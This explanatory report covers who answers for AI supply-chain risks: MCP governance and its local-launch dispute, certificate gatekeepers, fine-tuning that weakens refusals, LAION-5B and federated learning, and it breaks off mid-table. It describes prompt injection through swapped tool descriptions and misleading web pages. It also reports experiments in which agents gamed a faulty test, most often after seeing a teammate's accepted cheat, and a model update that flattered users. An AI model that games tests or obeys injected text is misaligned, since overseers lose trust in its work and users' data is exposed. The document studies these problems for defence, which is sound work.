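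A gatekeeper's power also depends on whether people can avoid it. A website can't choose its visitors' browsers, so it needs a certificate that all the main browsers accept. A company that emails its customers can't choose their mailbox providers either. The hosting firm in the earlier hospital example has less power because, if it refused to run any AI assistant that kept no log, the hospital could move to a less demanding host.

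### The price of relying on gatekeepers

A small number of unelected companies make these decisions. In RFC 9518 (2023), Mark Nottingham defines centralisation as a situation in which one party or a small group can exclusively control an internet function or profit from it. He warns that this concentrates power and can create a single point of failure. Open standards do little to prevent it. For example, anyone may run a mail server, but the work of dealing with spam has helped push most people towards a few large providers.

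Gatekeepers have interests of their own. Google runs a certificate authority, so when it removes another authority from Chrome, it removes a competitor. Several removals had strong public evidence behind them, and Google's commercial interest doesn't show that any were unjustified. But an authority that thinks Google has treated it unfairly can't appeal to an independent body within Chrome's programme.

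Browsers' rules for certificate authorities also cover more than misconduct. According to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal*, Chrome was due to remove three DigiCert entries from its list of trusted root certificates in July 2026 because Chrome requires authorities to keep website certificates separate from other kinds. *Chrome P-256 Certificate Warning* (Kade, 2026) reports that from March 2027 Chrome will show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates depend on authorities that use P-256, a common type of cryptographic key. Eight of the 64 large sites that Kade checked would be affected, including Google's Gmail. Changes like these may well improve security, but one company can impose them on the whole web within months.

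This power has some checks. Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft keep their own lists of trusted authorities, and on iPhones Apple's policies prevent Chrome from using Google's list. A company can set Chrome on its own computers to trust an authority that Google has rejected. Browser makers publish their policies, and Mozilla's *eMudhra*, the public record of that incident, lets outsiders follow it. These checks work best when the gatekeepers compete. If they all adopt the same rule, as the big mailbox providers largely did, a small sender has no alternative.

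Governments can restrain gatekeepers such as browser makers, but this may weaken the protection those gatekeepers provide. A European Union law of 2024 requires browsers to recognise website certificates from authorities that member states have approved. Browser makers and many security researchers objected that this would make it harder to remove a dangerous certificate authority. The final text lets browser makers take precautions if they have well-founded concerns about a security breach, but they have to justify these precautions to public authorities.

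## Who must fix a weakness in a protocol that everyone uses?

In November 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to use outside tools and data. Each application and each tool has to support only MCP, whereas connecting five applications to ten tools without a shared protocol could take fifty separate connectors.

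Products that support MCP include ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. Most developers add MCP to their programs with software kits. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, puts downloads of the main kits at close to half a billion a month. A poor security choice in these kits can reach thousands of applications, and the people who write the kits have no authority over those applications.

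### The four parts of an MCP system

| Part | What it does | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The AI application that people use | The deployer, or the company that sells the application |
| Client | Software inside the host that manages the connection to a server | The same organisation as the host |
| Server | A program that offers tools or data, such as a search of patient records | The tool's maker, or a user who installs a copy |
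| Authorisation server | Checks who is asking and issues tokens, which are temporary digital passes | The organisation that owns the data, or a company that manages logins for it |

Suppose the hospital's assistant uses MCP. The assistant is the host, and the volunteers' records tool is a server that the hospital has installed. When a doctor asks for a patient's notes, the model writes a request, the client sends it to the server, and the server fetches the file. MCP makes authorisation optional, but if the server requires it, the client first obtains a token from the hospital's login system and attaches it to the request.

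An assistant with many tools may need several authorisation servers in different organisations. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* points out that the client must then track which server is responsible for which tool.

### Who can change it

Anthropic no longer owns MCP. On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced a new body for AI software, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). Anthropic contributed the protocol to it, and OpenAI and the payments company Block contributed projects of their own.

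Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) explains that MCP keeps full autonomy over its technical direction after the move, while the foundation's board controls budgets, membership and the admission of new projects. The board can therefore pay for security work, but it can't order the maintainers to change the code.

Under the governance rules of the Model Context Protocol project, anyone can propose a change to the specification. Core maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint or remove core maintainers. Only the leads can propose changes to the governance rules. Those changes then need the support of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the approval of a Linux Foundation company.

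Maintainers serve as individuals, with no term limit and no seats for particular companies, but their employers still matter. In April 2026, according to an update from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, Den Delimarsky of Anthropic became the second lead maintainer, alongside David Soria Parra, and an Amazon engineer joined the core group. At least one Anthropic employee can therefore veto a change to a protocol that Anthropic gave away. The licence allows developers who disagree to copy and alter the kits, but a safer copy protects only the applications that adopt it.

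Each official kit's maintainers handle reports of security problems in it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* also requires them to check whether the other kits have the same flaw, so that all the fixes can be released together. If the flaw is in the specification, they raise it with the specification's maintainers. A Security Interest Group, which Delimarsky co-leads, discusses threats and routes reports that don't belong to any single kit. The procedure is clear for anything the maintainers agree is a flaw.

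### The dispute over local tools

An MCP server can run on a remote machine or on the same computer as the application. If it runs on the same computer, the application starts the server, and the two exchange text through standard input and output (stdio). The official kits start whatever program the application's settings specify.

The security company OX Security objected to this. Its researchers found that the kits started the program without checking it first. If the program was not an MCP server, the application showed an error message, but only after the program had run.

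This does no harm as long as only the computer's owner can change the settings. But some applications had settings pages that anyone on the internet could reach, and some AI coding assistants could change their own settings after reading a misleading web page. An outsider could then choose what the computer ran and take control of it.

OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report*, and published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (2026) on 15 April. Between those dates, Anthropic declined to change the design. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that Anthropic updated its security guidance to recommend using local connections "with caution". OX Security told Anthropic that it planned to publish, and Anthropic did not object.

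The researchers reported the problem to many other companies and projects. The blog flyingpenguin collected several of the replies.

| Who replied | What they replied | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Launching programs this way is an explicit part of the design, and a secure default | Developers of applications |
| LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications | Application authors must check input from untrusted sources | Developers of applications |
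| FastMCP, which makes software for building MCP servers | The MCP specification calls for it, so it is not a vulnerability | Nobody, or the authors of the specification |
| Cursor, a coding assistant | The user has to accept any change to the settings | The user |
| Google, for its Gemini CLI coding assistant | It is a known issue, with no fix planned soon | Nobody for the time being |

LangChain assigned responsibility to applications, while Cursor, itself an application, assigned it to its users. FastMCP cited a specification whose maintainers thought applications should do the checking. Any one of these replies might be right about its own product, but someone who uses several of these products could have no protection at any level.

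OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* also names Amazon and Nvidia projects among those that rejected its report. Some of the companies and projects listed replied that their software ran programs inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. OX Security accepted that a sandbox would keep an intruder away from other users' data, but noted that the intruder could still use the company's computing power.

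ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes another Anthropic statement, in which the company rejects the report because the user has to approve the change to the settings file. That statement probably concerns Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, because the kits have no user to ask.

MCP's security policy explains more fully why the kits do not try to defend the application against a malicious local server. Once someone has started such a server, it can already run any code. The policy warns that the local channel "is not a sandbox" and makes organisations responsible for confining a local server if they want it confined. This rule is sensible when the user chose to start the program, but it is a weaker answer to OX Security's complaint that someone else could make that choice.

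### How many computers were at risk?

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* estimates that the weakness affected software with more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and as many as 200,000 servers in all. The company has a commercial interest in these estimates because it sells security software and released protection against the weakness along with its findings.

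The download figure is a poor guide to the number of people at risk. The blog flyingpenguin gives 73 million downloads for the official Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a total of 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the official kit, so a single installation can count twice. Automated systems also download the same package repeatedly.

The practical tests are stronger evidence. The researchers ran commands on six live services with paying customers and listed ten products with vulnerabilities serious enough for the public catalogue of software flaws. The problem was real and fairly widespread, though nobody knows how many of the 200,000 servers an attacker could have taken over.

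### Nine of eleven registries

Developers often find MCP servers through registries, online directories where they can copy the settings for a new tool. OX Security tested 11 registries by submitting a harmless package that imitated a malicious server. Nine published it without a security review, according to bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. GitHub rejected the package, and Cline did not respond.

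Submitting one package to each registry shows that most would have accepted a dangerous one, and GitHub's refusal shows that checking submissions is practical. The test can't show how many existing listings are dangerous.

A registry could be a gatekeeper, but a weaker one than a browser maker, because a developer whose tool is rejected can list it elsewhere or publish the code. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* therefore advises companies to approve certain registries and block the rest. A company that does this gives those registries some power, at least over which tools its own staff can use.

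### Should the kits have changed?

OX Security's best argument is that a fix in the official kits would reach everyone who builds on them. Otherwise, tens of thousands of developers, most of them not security specialists, must each find and fix the problem. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, makes a similar point in *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026). Because the maintainers regard the behaviour as intended, developers have to fix it in thousands of separate places, and Curran expects mistakes to persist for years.

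The early record supports this. When OX Security published its list of ten vulnerable products, it marked three as patched, one as carrying a new warning, and the other six only as reported. LiteLLM has released a corrected version, but in May the researchers were still complaining that the makers of Windsurf, a coding assistant, had not replied. Any company that uses all ten products has what Varian calls a weakest-link problem.

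A change to the kits would take time to reach users, though OX Security sometimes writes as if it would work instantly. Each developer would have to adopt the new kit and release a new version of the application, and users would have to install it. The change would still save developers from working out the solution themselves.

Maintainers of a general protocol cannot know which programs each application should run. A programmer may want a coding assistant to start a tool she finished writing that morning, while a hospital's assistant needs to start only one records tool. Both assistants may be built with the same development kit, and a rule strict enough for the hospital would make the coding assistant useless.

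Smimite, whose company makes an MCP server, argues in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that the flaw is not in the protocol. The products on OX Security's list are applications that let untrusted people or text influence their settings, and MCP's development kit trusts the application to have checked those settings. Curran largely agrees that this looks like a failure by applications to check their input, which makes Anthropic's position less surprising than the headlines suggested.

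The researchers' own results also count against one of their proposals, which was for the kits to block high-risk programs and permit only approved ones. Two of the products they tested, Flowise and Upsonic, already had lists of approved programs, and the researchers got past both by misusing features of the listed programs. A similar list in the official kits might fail in the same way. According to flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a security product for use with MCP, the Flowise case proves that applications can't protect themselves as long as the kits will start any program. It could equally prove that such lists are a weak defence wherever developers put them.

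Two other proposals are more promising. One would let an application start only servers that its developer had defined in advance. The other, which OX Security's Moshe Siman Tov Bustan described to bdtechtalks, would block arbitrary programs by default but let a developer allow them with an option whose name makes the danger clear. The kit's maintainers would not have to guess what an application needed, because the application's developer would decide. RFC 3365 similarly made security features in internet protocols compulsory to implement but optional to use.

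Such an option would break existing applications that rely on the present behaviour until their developers switched it on. Many developers would do so, and they would still have to control who could reach the settings page. The option would help developers who don't realise that a line in a settings file can run a program.

Those developers make Anthropic's claim of a "secure default" hard to accept. An expert who knows how the kits behave can use them safely, but defaults matter most to people who don't know. Anthropic is more convincing when it argues that application developers must do part of the work, because only they know who can change an application's settings. The maintainers could have changed the default and still left that work to application developers.

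### What the protocol leaves to others

MCP leaves many decisions to the people who use it, including how to launch local tools. In a press release of 20 May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced guidance on the other decisions. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that adoption has outpaced the protocol's security model, and compares MCP to early web protocols, which also gave developers a lot of freedom and little direction.

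Many of the gaps concern access. MCP does not require servers to authenticate callers, and even servers that do often give every caller the same permissions, without distinguishing between permission to read a record and permission to delete it. The specification recommends that tokens expire but does not require it, and it lets developers decide what to log.

User approval is another weak point because many applications ask the user before they connect a new tool, but the tool can change afterwards without a second request. Each MCP tool comes with a description that the model uses to learn what the tool does. The guidance describes a demonstration in which researchers connected two servers to one application, a trusted one for WhatsApp and a malicious one. The malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use with one that led the application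 to reveal the user's messages.

The makers of the WhatsApp tool could not have foreseen this, because their server had no contact with the other one. The application was connected to both, so its developer could have made it ask the user again whenever a description changed, or kept one tool's text from influencing the use of another.

The NSA wants clearer specifications and better testing tools as well as more careful programming in applications. But the MCP specification states that the protocol itself cannot enforce principles such as user consent, so most of the agency's advice is for the organisations that adopt it. It advises them to choose servers that someone still maintains, review the code and keep sensitive data separate. The hospital would have to read the volunteers' code before installing it, which many hospitals could not manage.

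### Servers that anyone can reach

Censys, a company that scans the internet, began looking for MCP servers on 24 April 2026. Four days later it had found 12,520 services that anyone could contact, according to its *MCP Servers on the Internet*. By 6 May the total was over 21,000, but much of the rise may have come from the scanner finding servers that already existed.

Some of the servers advertised alarming abilities. Censys counted 1,056 services for querying databases and 687 for controlling computer systems. About 90 had tools with names such as "run_command". Censys read the servers' lists of tools but never tried to use one, so it doesn't know how many would have let a stranger use their tools. Some were probably decoys. One server that appeared to offer a company's secret keys had contents so implausible that Censys took it for a trap or a test.

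Censys counted servers that were already running and accepted connections from the internet, whereas OX Security counted applications that might let an outsider start a new program. A safer way to launch local tools would not protect the servers Censys counted. Their operators would have to require a login or take them off the public internet. MCP's maintainers could help by making authorisation compulsory for remote servers, though some, such as a public weather service, have little need for it.

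Cloud companies could also help, since eight networks carried about half of the services and Amazon's two networks alone carried 22.4%. They could warn customers whose servers accept requests from anyone, or refuse to connect servers that have no login. Warnings alone might achieve little, since in the trial, emailing network operators had no effect on whether they filtered forged packets.

Other weaknesses are in the servers' own code. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used AI to search more than 19,000 collections of MCP server code and estimates that between 600 and 1,650 of them contain flaws that an attacker could use. Trend Micro sells security products too, and the wide range shows how uncertain its estimate is. Even the lower figure would mean hundreds of separate repairs, each of which must be made by the server's author or someone willing to take over the code.

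### The specification of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the maintainers released the largest revision of MCP since its launch, mainly changing how applications and servers handle requests over the web. In earlier versions, a client and a server exchanged introductory messages and then opened a session, which let the server keep track of the client. The July version removes both steps. Each request now carries everything needed to answer it, so a popular service can run many copies of its server and any copy can respond.

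Kale, who builds systems that connect AI agents to company software, argues that this also moves much of the security work. A task that continues from one request to the next now depends on a handle, a piece of text that identifies the task. Suppose the records tool gives the hospital's assistant a handle for an open patient file. The handle passes through the conversation, where other tools may be able to read it. If the records tool doesn't check who sent the handle, it will show the file to anyone who has a copy of the handle.

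The table combines the duties that Kale draws from the new design with those that the Agentic AI Foundation describes.

| Duty | Who has to carry it out |
|---|---|
| Check on every request that the sender may use the handle | Server |
| Tie a long-running task to a person's identity, since there is no session to tie it to | Server |
| Reject tokens that were meant for a different server | Server |
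| Check which authorisation server sent a reply, if the reply names one | Client |
| Use login credentials only with the authorisation server that issued them | Client |
| Confine the interactive pages that servers can now send for display | Host |

The client's duties guard against mistaking one authorisation server's reply for another's. A client application that uses several servers could make this mistake and send a user's credentials to the wrong place. Checking the sender's name prevents this, but the client is required to check only when the reply includes a name.

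MCP enforced less before the July version than Kale suggests in describing the overall change as a shift of enforcement from the protocol to applications and servers. The NSA had pointed out in May that MCP did not define how to link a session to a person, and that developers could choose whether to do it. The July version removed a convenient place for a check that careful developers had added themselves. They now have to put it somewhere else, and careless developers are about as exposed as before.

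Yoshiyuki Tabata gives a calmer account for the Agentic AI Foundation, writing that the new login rules contain no new ideas and only apply established practice to MCP. This is true of the client rules in the table, and it makes them easier to follow because developers can use existing login software.

### Why older servers fall behind

According to Kale, the four main software kits and one from the cloud company Cloudflare supported the July version by the end of its first day. Servers already built with older kits did not change. Somebody has to rebuild each one with a new kit, test it and install it, but the NSA notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers.

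Operators who do maintain their servers may have good reasons to delay upgrading. The two versions begin a conversation differently, so a server that supports only the new one could lose users with older applications. The project has also adopted a 12-month deprecation policy. Such policies keep old features working for a fixed period after maintainers decide to drop them, which protects users from sudden failures but gives operators less reason to hurry.

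Censys's scan in April gives some idea of how long the delay can last. The maintainers had released a version in November 2025, but only 0.7% of the services reported using it, while 89.4% reported the version from March 2025. The comparison is not very reliable, because a server that supports several versions may answer in the one the scanner used, and Censys mistook the March version for the latest.

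The makers of the most popular AI applications could speed up adoption of a fix by refusing to connect to outdated servers. Browser makers force changes on websites in much the same way. But an application that did this too early would lose many of its tools at once, and its users could move to a competitor that still connected to those servers.

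## Who answers for a model or dataset after others have changed and combined it?

The maintainers of a protocol can publish a corrected version and ask everyone to install it. Correcting a published AI model is harder, because many people run a copy that someone else has altered. The hospital's assistant, for example, uses a version that a second firm adapted to medical language. If the original developer released a safer model, that firm would have to adapt it again, and the hosting firm would have to replace the old copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no guarantee that downstream developers will adopt such updates.

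People often get models from a hub, a website where anyone can upload or download models and datasets. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, one of the most widely used hubs, and traced how they descend from one another. Popular models have many descendants. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) found about 2,700 descendants of just four small models.

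*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if developers made it by fine-tuning, quantizing or merging existing models. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, such as medical records. Quantization stores a model's parameters less precisely so that it can run on cheaper machines. Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, often with no further training.

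### What further training does to refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a safety test applies only to the version tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model may pass while models derived from it would fail, and that nothing ensures anyone tests those models before people use them. Someone can also deliberately remove the refusals with only a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing.

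Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless examples, then measured how often they refused harmful requests in seven standard tests. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused less often than the model they came from. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
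|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Training on code made almost no difference to Qwen3, but it left the smaller Llama model refusing only 13.6% of harmful requests. Training on maths did little damage here, yet *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier research in which training on school maths problems made an older Llama model less safe. A developer therefore can't tell from the subject of the training data how much safety a model has lost.

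Each figure comes from a single training run, and the averages don't show how much results differ between tests. After medical training, the larger Llama model refused 79.5% of the requests in one test and 22.1% in another.

*DataShield* (2026) suggests that the loss occurs because fine-tuned models become more willing to comply with requests in general, even though they can still recognise harmful ones.

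In a case study, Seth and colleagues trained a clinical assistant on 8,000 consultations between doctors and patients. It did as well as before on medical exam questions, but its refusal rate in one standard test fell from 87% to 57.5%. A firm that adapted a model for hospitals and tested only its medical knowledge would miss this drop.

The results are more mixed for models that people have shared online. Han and Takahashi tested eight relatives of a small Llama model, which scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the developer's instruction-trained version. One of the eight was the developer's own version from before that training, and without it the average fall is about 3.1 points. One model scored 6.2 points higher than the instruction-trained version, and a family of Qwen models showed no average fall in safety. The researchers picked the models by hand and favoured well-documented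 ones, so the results may not be typical.

Seth and colleagues argue that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage, since the damage is in the adapted copy, not the original. Their repair experiments support this. For the larger Llama model fine-tuned on legal data, a quick patch that anyone with the right reference models could apply raised the refusal rate from 51.9% to 72.8%. Repeating the fine-tuning with a safeguard built in raised it to 93.6%, but only someone who still has the training data can do that.

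### What the next user can find out

Hubs let developers record what they changed in a model card, a page that describes a model's purpose, performance and risks. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card of some kind, 425 stated a licence, 376 included safety information and 106 referred to a policy on acceptable uses.

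The safety figure probably overstates how well the cards cover safety. Many contain only a general warning, for example that the model may generate harmful content, and don't explain how anyone tested the model. Documentation may also be worse across the wider hub than in its top 500. Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton School, cites an analysis of nearly 75,000 Hugging Face repositories in which fewer than half had a card, but doesn't name the study.

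Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg also found that model cards get shorter as developers build on one another's models, and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences tend to become more permissive, even when the original had restrictions. Chae and colleagues report that 61.4% of the top 500 models use permissive open-source licences, which leave little room for rules about use. If a developer publishes such rules separately, the licence may override them.

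A model hub could refuse to list an adapted model unless its model card reported results from safety tests run after the adaptation. Hugging Face's model card template includes sections on risks and limitations, but developers can leave them blank. Scanning uploads for malicious code is useful, but it would not reveal that a model had stopped refusing dangerous requests.

### LAION-5B, a dataset made of links

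Datasets can be even harder to correct, because their makers may not hold the data. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, published LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the public web. LAION took the links from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Anyone training a model on LAION-5B had to download the images from the original websites.

In December 2023, Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023). Thiel compared the dataset with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and used software to find similar ones. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

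LAION withdrew the dataset at once and urged users to delete their copies or remove the links. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from journalists one day before publication, although the Stanford group had known for weeks or even months. A private warning would have let LAION act sooner.

On 30 August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had compared the dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead. Anyone with an old copy can delete the links that are missing from the new version. Comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which links led to abuse images, because LAION also removed tens of millions of other links.

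LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on the number of links to abuse images that its partners knew about. The total number of links to abuse images could be higher, because the comparison could not find images the partners had not yet identified. The fingerprints LAION used also match only exact copies of a file.

In *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, O'Brien and Hadero (2023) asked several of the organisations involved about their part in this.

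| Party | What it could have done | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Websites with the images | Find and delete them, which would have broken the links | Left at least some online until Thiel's study |
| Common Crawl | Screen the pages it archived | Its director said that filtering was up to LAION |
| LAION | Compare the links with lists of known abuse images before release | Used its own filters, which missed some |
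| Companies training models | Check the images they downloaded, or keep the model private | Stability AI said it filtered out unsafe content; Google audited a LAION dataset, found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and kept its Imagen model private in 2022 |
| Hubs | Stop offering the dataset, and models known to produce abuse images | Hugging Face said it worked with regulators and child-safety groups to remove abusive material |

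LAION was in the best position to act early, because a check before release would have protected everyone downstream. Its leaders had discussed the possibility of such images in 2021, according to 404 Media. By early 2023 it also had fingerprints of all the images in the dataset, computed for another security purpose. But how much a check finds depends heavily on the list of known fingerprints it uses. Fingerprints from the Internet Watch Foundation, LAION's existing partner, matched only 18 links, while those from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection matched 1,129.

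LAION had advised against using the dataset for finished products, but Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* says this warning was largely ignored. The companies that ignored it can't put all the blame on LAION. Google's audit shows that a company training a model could look for problems itself and act on what it found.

### Models that nobody can take back

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old version. The most notorious of these was the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Thiel wrote in the report that the abuse images probably had some influence on what such models produce, but not necessarily a major one, since a model can combine what it has learned separately about children and about sex.

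Even the question of who released Stable Diffusion 1.5 has no simple answer. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) attributes it to Runway, with funding from Stability AI, but Stability AI says it did not release that version. Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in August 2024, days after a researcher asked why it was still available. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway as saying it was retiring models nobody actively maintained.

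By then, many people had the model on their own computers. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told O'Brien and Hadero.

People can also move a model from one hub to another. Pressure from payment companies led a hub called Civitai to ban models that imitate real people, but it didn't make the models disappear. Users downloaded more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

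Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn, a child-safety organisation, has proposed that hubs recognise abusive models by their fingerprints, as companies already do with images. This would stop simple re-uploads but be less effective against altered copies, because even slight further training changes an exact fingerprint.

Records of which model came from which data can be wrong too. Hugging Face's page for part of the cleaned dataset lists several models as trained on it, including some last updated in October 2023, ten months before the cleaned version existed. Someone who relied on that page could conclude that these earlier models had never used the old data, when they probably had.

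### Safe parts, unsafe whole

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how sound components can combine to cause harm. An employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service then classifies the case as a mental health crisis, a language model writes a response to the crisis, and the passing remark results in a formal report.

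Testing the language model alone would not reveal this problem. Testing the whole chatbot might, but it would not show which components had combined to cause it. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to follow data from one component to the next. Their argument is conceptual and does not measure how often such failures occur. Merging models carries a similar risk. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that none of the originals did.

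*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides experimental evidence that a model's behaviour depends on what surrounds it. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, Vaid set programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

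| What the agent encountered | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A shared record with only honest work | 4% |
| A shared record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had, in nearly every case, rejected | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no neighbour that cheated | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour that cheated | 44% |

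The agents in the table all ran on the same OpenAI model. A test of that model working alone would have suggested that it rarely cheats. The shared record gave agents a working way to cheat and, if the cheat was marked as accepted, a sign that cheating was allowed. Even an agent working alone often cheated after reading one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

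The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

One researcher controlled the agents, the records and the tests in these experiments, and in most of them also planted the first cheat, so they don't show how agents from different companies would influence one another. But they suggest that whoever runs a shared record has a duty to mark work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see. Vaid recommends this because a cheat is much harder to contain once other agents have seen it approved.

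### Should the original developer answer for later changes?

Original developers can foresee many of the changes that weaken their models' safeguards. Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Under Thompson's test for ignorance, a competent developer could hardly claim that such changes were unforeseeable.

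The original developer can also provide some protections that nobody can easily add later, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues describe one filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. Filtering out an entire scientific field seems to give lasting protection, although one attempt with an OpenAI model did not work. Filtering is less useful for preserving simple behaviors such as refusing harmful requests.

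Developers reply that they can't answer for copies they can't recall or monitor. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, then restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Someone can remove the safeguards from any such model with enough further training, and its developer may never find out.

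This is a good argument against making the original developer responsible for every later use, but a poor one against duties before release, when the developer still has control. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the open-weight developer Z.AI, conclude that developers should set stricter safety limits for open models because they can't add controls after release. Testing for foreseeable changes is also practical. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that OpenAI assessed how well its open-weight models resisted tampering before releasing them in August 2025.

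People who alter models also have an excuse for making them less safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that merging a model with its own raw version made it score worse on a test for toxic language. The paper argues that this creates no new risk for the community because anyone can already download the raw version. That may be true of people who want an unsafe model, but it doesn't help a hospital that thinks it is getting the safer one.

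A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each party can still change. The original developer would test common kinds of fine-tuning before release and publish how much they reduced the model's safety. The firm that adapted the model for medicine would repeat the safety tests on its own version, whether or not the law treats it as the new provider. The hospital would test the whole assistant with its own records tool and permissions. If the adapted model came from a hobbyist who had tested nothing, the hospital would also have to run the safety tests on that model or choose another.

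## Who is responsible when several organisations train one model?

A firm that adapts a finished model can test its own version before passing it on. This is harder when several organisations train one model together, because they all shape every version and none of them sees all the data behind it.

The usual method is federated learning, which Google researchers developed for phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to learn from data that was too private or too large to collect in one place. Hospitals use the method because privacy laws restrict the sharing of patient records. It works in rounds:

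1. A coordinator sends every member the current model.
2. Each member trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each member sends back the changes to the model's parameters, called its update, and keeps the data.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, giving more weight to members with more data, and adds the average to the model.
5. The coordinator sends out the new model, and the next round begins.

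With three members, the formula is:

new model = old model + (*n*₁*u*₁ + *n*₂*u*₂ + *n*₃*u*₃) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃)

Here *n* is the number of patients a hospital has and *u* is its update. A real update contains a number for each of the model's parameters, often millions, but this example uses only one. Suppose hospitals A, B and C send updates of 2, 3 and 10. If they have equally many patients, the parameter rises by 5. If A and B have 450 patients each and C has 100, it rises by 3.25. C could increase that to 6.25 by claiming to have 900 patients, so somebody should check the patient counts that members report.

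### How masks hide a bad update

An update can reveal patterns in the data that produced it, so secure aggregation hides each update from the coordinator. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

| Hospital | Real update | Masks | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +4 (with B), +2 (with C) | 8 |
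| B | 3 | −4 (with A), +3 (with C) | 2 |
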